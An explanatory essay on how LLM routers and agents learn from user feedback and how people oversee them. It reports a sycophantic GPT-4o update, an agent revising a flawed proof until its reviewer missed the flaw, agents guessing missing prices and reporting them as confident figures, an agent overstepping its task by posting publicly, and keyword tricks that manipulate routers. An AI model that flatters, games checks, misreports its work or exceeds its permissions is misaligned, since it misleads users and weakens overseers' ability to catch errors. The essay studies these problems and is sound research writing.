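Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim to make that finer choice in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. On a mathematics prompt, models A and B might score 1.2 and 0.4, which predicts that people will prefer A's answer 69% of the time. On a request for a poem, they might score 0.3 and 0.9, and the predicted share falls to 35%.

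Separate rankings for each topic would need far more votes. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes needed for a stable ranking would take around a million votes in total. A single model trained on every prompt can apply what it learns from related topics to SQL.

The team trained this model much like a reward model, on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. But it takes only the prompt as input, not a finished response, and it has a separate output for each candidate model.

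Arena voters can also choose "both bad", which carries information that an ordinary comparison lacks. To use it, Frick and colleagues imagined a bad model with a score fixed at zero. For two real models with scores a and b, the probability of a "both bad" vote is then

1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Two models that both score 0 get this verdict a third of the time, compared with 6% of the time for two that both score 2. The scores therefore have a meaningful zero, and a router could use them to recognise prompts that no available model handles well.

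With no limit on cost, the router picks the highest-scoring model. With a limit, it maximises the expected win rate against a set of opponents while keeping the expected cost within budget. Suppose an expensive model costs 10 units and wins 70% of the time, a cheap one costs 1 unit and wins 50%, and the budget is 4. The best policy uses the expensive model a third of the time, which costs 4 units on average and wins about 57% of the time. The budget applies to each prompt separately, so money saved on an easy prompt can't be spent on a hard one.

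Frick and colleagues tested four sizes of the router on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, entering each as if it were an ordinary model. People made 8,616 comparisons. The best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. On the Arena's scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The lead was 51 points when the team compared each system's score in its weakest category, so the router's main strength was avoiding its candidates' weaknesses.

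The people who tested the router came from the same website as those whose votes trained it, so the test measures how well it suits Arena users. But the router's largest version also scored higher than any single model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. Training on votes alone had helped RouteLLM's routers little on such questions. The newer router learned from about 23 times as many votes, but the two teams also used different models and tests, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

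The method can also rank models for one person by combining the rankings for that person's past prompts. This ranking reflects what the person asks about, but it is based on everyone's votes, so someone who likes terse answers to programming questions will still get the model that most voters prefer for programming.

### Learning from the answer that users actually see

Arena voters see two answers to each prompt, but a deployed router usually shows one, so a rating covers only the chosen model's answer. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats this as a *contextual bandit*, the same problem LASER faced with reward models but with information about each prompt. Like BayesianRouter, the router has to keep trying models whose quality is still uncertain, but here users may get a worse answer as a result.

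Recent designs differ in what they ask of the user:

- **A yes or no.** *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) has users report whether an answer met their needs. The router tries to keep costs low while maintaining a chosen level of satisfaction.
- **A yes, or another try.** In *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025), a dissatisfied user gets an answer from a newly chosen model, which also receives the previous answer. This continues until the user is satisfied or the attempts run out.
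- **A choice between two.** *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) has two models answer, and the user's preference updates the router. Each comparison requires two answers.

Most users rate nothing, so the amount of feedback matters. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on *regret*, the total quality lost by not always making the best choice. Their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. If the router learns only about the chosen model rather than all of them, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of models, so with nine models it is three times as high.

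Starting with a trained router can spare users the worst of this. *OrcaRouter* (2026) first learns from data that include a result for every candidate model on every prompt. The operator can then freeze the router or let it keep learning from live feedback.

Old usage logs can be a misleading substitute for such data. Suppose an earlier router sent 100 easy prompts to a small model and 100 hard ones to a large model, and users liked 85 of the small model's answers and 70 of the large one's. The small model looks better only because its prompts were easier. Moslem and Kelleher describe a 2025 method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects for how the earlier router assigned prompts, but no correction can help if the small model never received a hard prompt.

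### Personal routers and simulated people

A router could also learn that two people want different models for the same prompt. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, 2025) represents users, prompts and models as points in a network, with links that record which model each user chose. The router then predicts the missing links. It beat the strongest earlier methods by 15.38% in one test and 9.83% in another. For new users, with only a few examples, it reached about 65% of the fully trained version's performance.

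Both tests used simulated users. In one, the users differed in how they weighed quality against cost, and in the other, a language model played the users. In *LLMRouter* (2026), a software framework for building routers, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 receives one of 200 invented descriptions, such as a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy who volunteers in a hospice, and picks the answer it predicts that person would prefer. The router learns from those choices. If they reflect a stereotype of Italian nurses, the router may learn it and choose answers for real nurses to match.

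Terms such as "user preference" and "feedback" cover signals with very different origins. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* is one example. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) states that its experiments replayed stored benchmark results as if they were live feedback.

Many routers use no preferences. EmbedLLM, for example, learns from records of which models answered which questions correctly. Moslem and Kelleher describe routers trained by reinforcement learning, with methods including PPO and GRPO. They also describe HAPS, a 2026 system that chooses a model and then generates a small set of extra weights to adapt that model to the prompt.

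| Router or framework | What it learns from | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *RouteLLM* | Votes, added comparisons and test results | People, GPT-4 and answer keys |
| *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* | Votes | People |
| *PersonalizedRouter* | Choices between models | Simulated users |
| *LLMRouter*, personalised version | Choices between answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 playing invented people |
| *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* | Quality and cost of the chosen model | Benchmark records |
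| EmbedLLM | Correct and incorrect answers | Answer keys |

Answer keys work well for questions with one right answer, and they are easy to reuse. But they contain no information about tone, length or taste, and only people can supply it.

### Routers that respond to the topic instead of the difficulty

A router is supposed to save money by recognising easy prompts. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested this on three routers from the RouteLLM project and two commercial ones from Amazon. Many of their prompts were deliberately simple, so that a weak model could answer them as well as a strong one. The table shows the percentage of these that each router sent to its strong model.

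| Prompts | RouteLLM (matrix factorisation) | Amazon, Llama models | Amazon, Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programming | 100 | 32 | 30 |
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8 | 24 | 7 |
| Simple arithmetic | 100 | 70 | 64 |
| Translation | 100 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Harmful requests | 4 | 69.3 | 10 |

The RouteLLM router responded to a prompt's apparent subject. It sent a one-step sum to GPT-4o because the prompt looked like mathematics. The team then added mathematical or coding keywords to prompts about other subjects, such as writing and role-play, which the router had been sending to the weak model. On average, 98% of these decisions flipped to the strong model. The paper doesn't give the keywords or the number of altered prompts, so the exact rate matters less than the shift towards the strong model. Anyone who knows this can add such keywords to get the expensive model, and a user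 who mentions an equation can get it by accident.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. As it rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of mathematics prompts going to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, and prompts in other categories moved to the weak model too. The router evidently gave most mathematics prompts similar estimates, so changing the threshold could do little to separate easy prompts from hard ones.

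The RouteLLM router sent 96% of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every one it received. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the plainly worded ones. Kassem and colleagues found that most of the harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled prompts in the training data. Preference votes may contribute, since a person who asks for something harmful is likely to vote for the model that provides it. A developer can add a safety filter before the router, but can't assume that the strong model's safeguards protect the whole system.

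### How much could a perfect router gain?

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers under common conditions, with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. It also calculated the score of an *oracle*, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports average accuracies for a pool of 20 small models.

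| Way of choosing | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Four leading routers | 70.3 to 71.9 |
| Best model for each set of questions | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The leading routers beat the best single model by at most four points, and a fifth router, RouterDC, did worse than that model. Avengers, one of the leaders, groups similar prompts and uses the model that did best on each group. Picking one model for each set of questions would have done slightly better than any router. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the gain may come from recognising broad subjects, which fits what Kassem and colleagues observed.

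When cost mattered and the pool included larger models, the best results were 4% higher accuracy than GPT-5, or the same accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several routers failed to match GPT-5 at any price. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower, although it chose from a different set of models.

A 20-point gap between the best router and the oracle may overstate how much routers can improve, because the oracle picks a model based on which answers turned out to be right. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by each tossing its own coin. Each is right half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. No real router could do better than 50% on average, because the question gives no clue about which coin will land correctly.

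Shihab and colleagues therefore separate the oracle's gain from two smaller quantities: the most that any router could gain from the information available before the models answer, and what a trained router actually gains on new questions. They measured the oracle's gain and the trained router's gain with eight models of up to 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Best single model, % | Best router, % | Oracle, % | Share of the oracle's gain achieved |
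|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 7.6% |

Three of these tests offer four possible answers to each question. If eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time, so luck could account for a good part of the oracle's score. The middle quantity, the limit for routers that see only the prompt, remains unknown. The routers tested so far have done poorly, but prompts may contain useful information that those routers don't use.

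Even the small gains are uncertain. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions. After accounting for having picked the best of several models and routers, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out a true gain of zero on any of the four tests.

These benchmarks count correct answers, so they cannot show whether people like a router's choices. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) measures this with a public website. A user submits a prompt and a budget, and 19 routers each recommend a model. The two models with the most recommendations write answers, and the user votes without knowing which model wrote which answer. Every router that recommended the winner gets credit.

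By 8 June 2026 the site had 109 votes. RouteLLM's matrix factorisation router, trained partly on human votes, ranked first, and its recommendations won 67% of the time. Another RouteLLM design, which weights past votes by their similarity to the new prompt, won 27% of the time. Lai and colleagues call the results preliminary. Even a router that took part in all 109 comparisons would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

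The voting rule also favours conventional choices. If one router recommends an unusual model that would have given the best answer, but the others all recommend two popular ones, the user never sees that answer and the router gets no credit. Li and colleagues found that routers do badly in this situation. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, Avengers picked a correct model only 24.6% of the time.

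## How can people correct several models while they work on a task?

People can vote to train a router on which of two models to prefer, but in a written comment they can also explain what the losing model should have done differently. Someone who writes "the route is right, but you've used the weekday timetable" has shown what to keep, what went wrong and how to fix it.

A comment helps only if a model can read it and make the change. When several models contributed to the answer, the system also has to decide which one should act on the comment.

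### Training on comments

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, developed an early method of training on comments, called imitation learning from language feedback:

1. The answering model drafts a response.
2. A person writes a comment on what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model receives the task, the draft and the comment, and writes several new versions.
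4. A filter picks out the best version, and the answering model trains to imitate it.

In one example, a program that should have added up every other number in a list added up all of them. The comment explained the mistake and suggested selecting every other number first. The rewriting model made that change, and the new program passed its tests. The training examples contain the task and the rewritten program but not the comment, so the answering model learns to do the task without a comment.

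The main experiment used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 short Python problems with automatic tests. The model wrote 30 programs for each problem, and all 30 failed for about a third of the problems. For each of these, annotators chose a failed program, explained how to fix it and wrote a corrected version. The team trained the rewriting model on 44 of these problems, then gave it comments on 128 others. It produced at least one working program for 78 of the 128, and the team trained the answering model on these 78 programs.

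The table shows how often a program then passed all the tests on 100 other problems.

| What the answering model trained on | Programs that passed, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26 |
| Reference solutions from the problem set | 22 |
| Rewrites by InstructGPT, based on its own comments | 25 |
| Corrections written by people | 33 |
| Rewrites based on people's comments | 36 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions did badly because they were less like the model's own code. The 3-point lead over human corrections is too small to show that rewrites are better. But the content of the comments mattered. When the team gave CodeGen-Mono comments on the wrong problems, before any training, its chance of repairing a program within ten tries fell from 13.8% to 4.0%.

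A comment and a corrected program together took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23. The same money would have bought 33 to 230 preference labels at the prices the Skywork team later paid.

The method also works where no automatic test exists. For summaries of Reddit posts, a language model judged which of five rewrites best followed the comment. The best results came from using comments to train the model that wrote the summaries and preference pairs to train a reward model that chose among its drafts. The chosen summaries were about as good as human-written ones.

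InstructGPT's comments were less accurate and less relevant than people's. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved, and it later did with CriticGPT's critiques of code.

### Turning thousands of comments into a few rules

Most users never comment, and each comment concerns a single response. *System-Level Natural Language Feedback* (2023) describes a way to apply comments beyond that response. The researchers worked with BlenderBot 2, a chatbot in which one model writes a search query and another writes an answer from the search results.

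A program grouped 5,135 comments on the queries by similarity. People then read the groups and wrote four criteria: a query should rephrase the question in keywords, be specific, use common words and be concise. The team prompted GPT-3.5 with these criteria to rewrite 1,000 unsatisfactory queries. A classifier trained on users' yes-or-no ratings filtered out the poor rewrites. The team then trained the query model on the remaining rewrites and 1,000 queries that users had liked.

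On test conversations, the share of queries that a classifier rated satisfactory rose from 8.8% to 29.0%. Training on the liked queries alone raised it to only 12.9%. But a classifier had also selected the training data, so part of the gain may come from learning what the classifier accepts. The average query grew from about three words to between five and six, although one of the criteria was to be concise, so a model trained on rewritten examples may not follow even a clear rule.

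The team handled comments on the search queries separately from comments on the answers. This matters because a bad answer can follow from a good search. In 16% of about 14,000 comments on answers, the user pointed to a search result that contained the right information. The query had worked in those cases, so retraining the query model would have been a mistake.

### Which model made the mistake?

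Suppose two parents ask whether annual aquarium passes would save money if they visit four times with their child. A planner model lists the steps, a researcher model looks up prices and a writer model writes the answer. An adult ticket costs $30 and a child's costs $20, so four visits cost $320. The passes cost $250, so the family would save $70. The system replies that they would save $110, because it used the adult price for all three people.

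Any of the three models could have caused this.

| Faulty model | What happened | Useful correction | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The plan asks for "the ticket price" and leaves out children | "Look up a price for each age group" | The plan, and then the notes and answer |
| Researcher | The plan asks for both prices, but the researcher finds only one and reports $30 for everyone | "Find the child's price, and tell me if you can't" | The notes, and then the answer |
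| Writer | The notes contain both prices, but the writer uses $30 throughout | "Use the child's price for the child" | Only the answer |

The parents see the same sentence in all three cases, so a thumbs-down doesn't show which one happened. Even a precise comment, such as "children pay $20", may fix only this answer. If the researcher tends to guess missing prices, the next family will get the same kind of error.

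Training all three models on the final verdict would also penalise good work. If each model makes a mistake on 10% of tasks, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, then the answer is right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and wrong 27.1%. The researcher model contributes a mistake to only 0.10/0.271 = 37% of the wrong answers, so 63% of its penalties would be for correct work.

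Thousands of such verdicts would still contain some information, because the answer is wrong every time the researcher makes a mistake and only 19% of the time when it doesn't. But a person trying to correct one answer doesn't have thousands of verdicts, so they need to read the plan and then the notes to find the first mistake. Correcting the notes and rerunning the writer can show whether the writer works properly, but not whether the planner or the researcher caused the bad notes.

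### Steering agents during the work

Two recent systems let people make corrections before the final answer is ready. Both use *agents*, language models that carry out a task in steps with tools such as a web browser. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype for everyday computer tasks. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics. Its project coordinator divides the work among parallel workstreams, each with its own coordinator and specialised agents.

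Magentic-UI and the AI co-mathematician both begin by planning with the user. Magentic-UI proposes a list of steps, each assigned to a particular agent, and starts work only when the user accepts it. For example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger can change the browsing agent's step before the agent searches Amazon. The AI co-mathematician starts with a conversation about the research question, and the user approves a set of goals.

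Magentic-UI also asks for approval before consequential actions. It always asks before actions its developers classed as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before those they classed as harmless, such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a judge model decides whether to ask. The AI co-mathematician relies more on reviewer agents, all of which must accept a workstream's report before it counts as finished. If they don't, the user sees a warning.

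An agent that gets stuck can ask the user for help. The Orchestrator can assign a step to the user as it would to another agent, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. In one demonstration, the AI co-mathematician reported that a computer search was too slow and asked the user for a mathematical idea to narrow it.

After a task, Magentic-UI can save a plan based on the full record, including the user's messages, so a correction made once can guide similar tasks later. Users can inspect and edit these plans. The AI co-mathematician instead keeps a record of failed approaches, which helps the user and the agents avoid repeating them.

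### How much does a person's help improve the results?

The evaluations measure very different things, and only the first two rows of the table compare results with and without help.

| System and test | Who helped | Size of test | Correct without help | Correct with help | Tasks in which agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, GAIA | Simulated user with a solution plan | 162 tasks | 30.3% | 51.9% | 10% |
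| Magentic-UI, GAIA | Simulated user based on a stronger model | 162 tasks | 30.3% | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Magentic-UI, three everyday tasks | 12 real people | 31 completed attempts | Not measured | 48% | Not reported |
| AI co-mathematician, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Nobody | 48 problems | 48% | Not measured | None possible |

GAIA is a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. In the first row, the simulated user was a language model that had a human-written plan for solving each question. It gave feedback on Magentic-UI's plan, answered requests for help and supplied a final answer if the agents produced none. It supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained could come from those answers. It also accidentally revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents did answer.

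Requests for help explain only part of the improvement. When the stronger model acted as the user, the system solved about 20 more tasks than it did alone, but it asked for help in only seven tasks. The rest of the gain must have come from changes to the plan, answers the user supplied, or chance.

Mozannar and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can intervene at any time, not only when asked. But real users also overlook mistakes, and few have a worked solution to the question they are asking. A better model can improve results more than either simulated user did. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o in this test, and by July 2025 the best autonomous system had scored 80% on a separate set of GAIA questions.

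The AI co-mathematician scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. This was a record at the time, and the Gemini model it is based on scored 19%. The developers switched off the system's questions to the user for this test. The result therefore suggests that the way the agents divide and review their work helps, although it used more computation, but it is not evidence about human steering.

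That evidence comes from case studies. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, and it started one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. A reviewer agent found a gap in one proof. Lackenby read the criticism, realised he could fill the gap and told the system how, and it wrote a complete proof. Because the reviewer had already located the gap, Lackenby could comment directly on that step.

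Zheng and colleagues report two other successes but add that some users found the system less effective, so we can't tell from these cases how often steering works. The reviewers can also fail. An agent that can't repair an argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw, which resembles overoptimisation. In other cases, the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision.

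### Do people notice the errors?

The 31 attempts in the table come from sessions in which people supervised three tasks at once. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report how often the person and the agents together got the wrong result:

- One of nine attempts to order a pizza.
- Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers.
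- Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the system couldn't find a child's price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the trouble came from dividing attention.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In a later experiment, 12 other people judged finished answers using either the original record of the agents' steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they rejected two good answers with the original and none with the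 new one.

People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds before. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's account of its work, even when that account was wrong.

Checking an answer took nearly four minutes on average in both conditions. If three agents each delivered an answer every ten minutes, a person would need more than 11 minutes to check each batch and would fall further behind every time. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped an agent's reasoning when reading it took too much time or attention. One said that following it too closely turned the user into a "maintainer of AI".

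A study of 36 people working with a single coding agent suggests that people often miss hidden defects while feeling confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave participants correct programs, programs that visibly failed a check, and programs that passed the check but had hidden defects. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. When they missed hidden defects, some had run only general checks, and others had misread evidence of the defect.

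Asking people for approval doesn't ensure that they think carefully either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent attempted seven actions that went beyond its task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Thirty-five participants set standing rules that allowed an action, blocked it or required the agent to ask. Participants approved 133 of the agent's 199 requests, and all but two people approved at least one. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since everyone the agent asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight. But 15 of 31 people also approved the public post.

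*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity recognise "approval fatigue", in which users get used to requests and stop examining them. Asking less often reduces the burden but leaves more actions unchecked. Half of the 12 Magentic-UI users thought the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before making payments. Four wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting an action.

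The timing of a request also limits what a person can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a later detail. The right threshold for involving people remains unknown, especially when one person supervises many agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends grouping related actions for review and having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

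Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest another remedy is to make hidden errors visible. In the aquarium example, the researcher could leave the child's price blank instead of guessing, and the writer could refuse to calculate a saving without it. The parents would then see a missing number, which is much easier to notice than a wrong one.

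## What happens when users' reactions become the training signal?

The parents in the aquarium example may not notice that the system guessed the child's price. If they like the answer, they may click thumbs-up. Training on many such clicks would teach the system to guess missing prices, because users react better to a confident figure than to a blank.

Developers value users' reactions because they come from real use and cost almost nothing to collect. OpenAI used them to train an update to its answering model GPT-4o and, a few months later, a router. The website Chatbot Arena collects them as votes and uses them to rank models, and other developers train routers on those votes. All three uses had problems in 2025.

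### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it favoured answers people would approve of over better ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

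OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals for criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this reward and the update's other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user feedback more weight in a sum of rewards can make a flattering answer beat a frank one, even if the primary signal still scores every answer as before. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for feedback, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account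 gives no weights.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI usually tests such adjustments separately and then combines them. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but separate tests can miss a joint effect. Suppose a frank answer leads by 2.5 points and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1. The frank answer still wins when each change is tested alone, but loses by 0.5 when all three are combined.

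OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving a new one to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. However, the test measured thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded thumbs clicks, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

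Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results were good.

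OpenAI's promise to block launches addresses the mistake more directly than the new weighting does, because a person may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them. It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed this reward while keeping the other changes.

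### The GPT-5 router and its withdrawal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users got several models under one name. OpenAI's system card describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases this choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It was trained on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

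Users who switch between models can reveal dissatisfaction without being asked, but the reason for a switch is ambiguous. Someone who leaves the reasoning model may have disliked its answer or just got tired of waiting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, only paying users had a menu for picking models at launch, so free users could not send this signal through the menu.

The launch went badly for reasons that had little to do with these signals. VentureBeat reported faulty model switching, and OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) identified the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a public question session with OpenAI's team. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some people had used their favourite models as therapists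 or friends.

Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and brought back a menu with the options Auto, Fast and Thinking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025). People lost their old models on the day the router arrived, so their anger is weak evidence of how well the router chose between models.

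The router changed which models people used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives figures that Altman released soon after the launch. Use of the slower reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures don't measure how often people needed a reasoning model.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on Go, its cheapest subscription, to the reasoning model. Their questions then went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the purpose was "to maximize choice".

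The technology magazine WIRED, as summarised by The Decoder, reported other reasons. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and a source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI money, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents cost as the motive. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

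These explanations are compatible. People who dislike waiting may complain, use ChatGPT less, and cost OpenAI less when a fast model answers them. User choice is the least convincing explanation, because OpenAI could have kept automatic switching as an option. Fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model when they had to select one themselves, so the new default probably put most of them back on the fast model. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source.

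If that claim is true, the router's training signals left out something important. A person who gives up after two minutes and closes the app may never rate the answer or switch models. The daily count of users falls if such people stop coming back, but it may also rise when a chatbot flatters people, so it is no better as a sole measure of quality.

The rollback also affected safety. In a statement Willison quoted, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had announced in September 2025 that OpenAI was testing a routing system for sensitive and emotional topics. It could send a single message to a better-suited model and then return to the usual one. According to The Decoder, free users lost this protection in December, and OpenAI justified the change by saying GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

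Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months.

| Date | Free and Go plans | Plus and Pro plans |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The router chooses | The router chooses, or the user picks a model |
| 11 December 2025 | The fast model answers unless the user selects Thinking | No change |
| 10 June 2026 | No change | A new menu offers levels of reasoning, and users can turn automatic switching on or off |
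| 14 September 2026 | No change | OpenAI retires automatic switching to reasoning, but keeps it for safety |

By late October 2026, a user's subscription largely determined which model answered ordinary chats. Plus and Pro users got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. Users decided for themselves when a question needed more reasoning, a decision OpenAI had built the router to make.

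Users' reactions can still affect a model's default settings. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That observation doesn't show whether the faster answers were as good.

### The dispute over Arena votes

Unlike ChatGPT's users, who react to one company's models, Chatbot Arena's users vote between models from many companies. RouteLLM and Prompt-to-Leaderboard both trained their routers on these votes. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A high score brings publicity, so companies have a reason to aim for votes directly.

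*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that companies could test several unreleased versions on the site under false names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

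Publishing only the best result raises the published score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of one model, and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring copy will be about 20 points above its true level. New votes gradually remove this bonus, with about 10 points left once the copy has received as many new votes as it did in testing.

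The team tested this by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. LMArena is right that a gap this size is ordinary noise, but a company allowed to publish only its best result can still benefit from it.

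The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it. One passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The organisers objected that these figures depend on the researchers' assumption about how much the simulated versions differ. The organisers themselves estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as more votes arrive.

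That smaller estimate concerns the advantage a version gets from luck. If voters really do prefer one version, its advantage will not fade. The organisers consider this a benefit because testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will find the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other purposes.

In April 2025 the organisers said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to optimise for human preference and should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. People may have voted sincerely, but for the customised model rather than the one developers could download.

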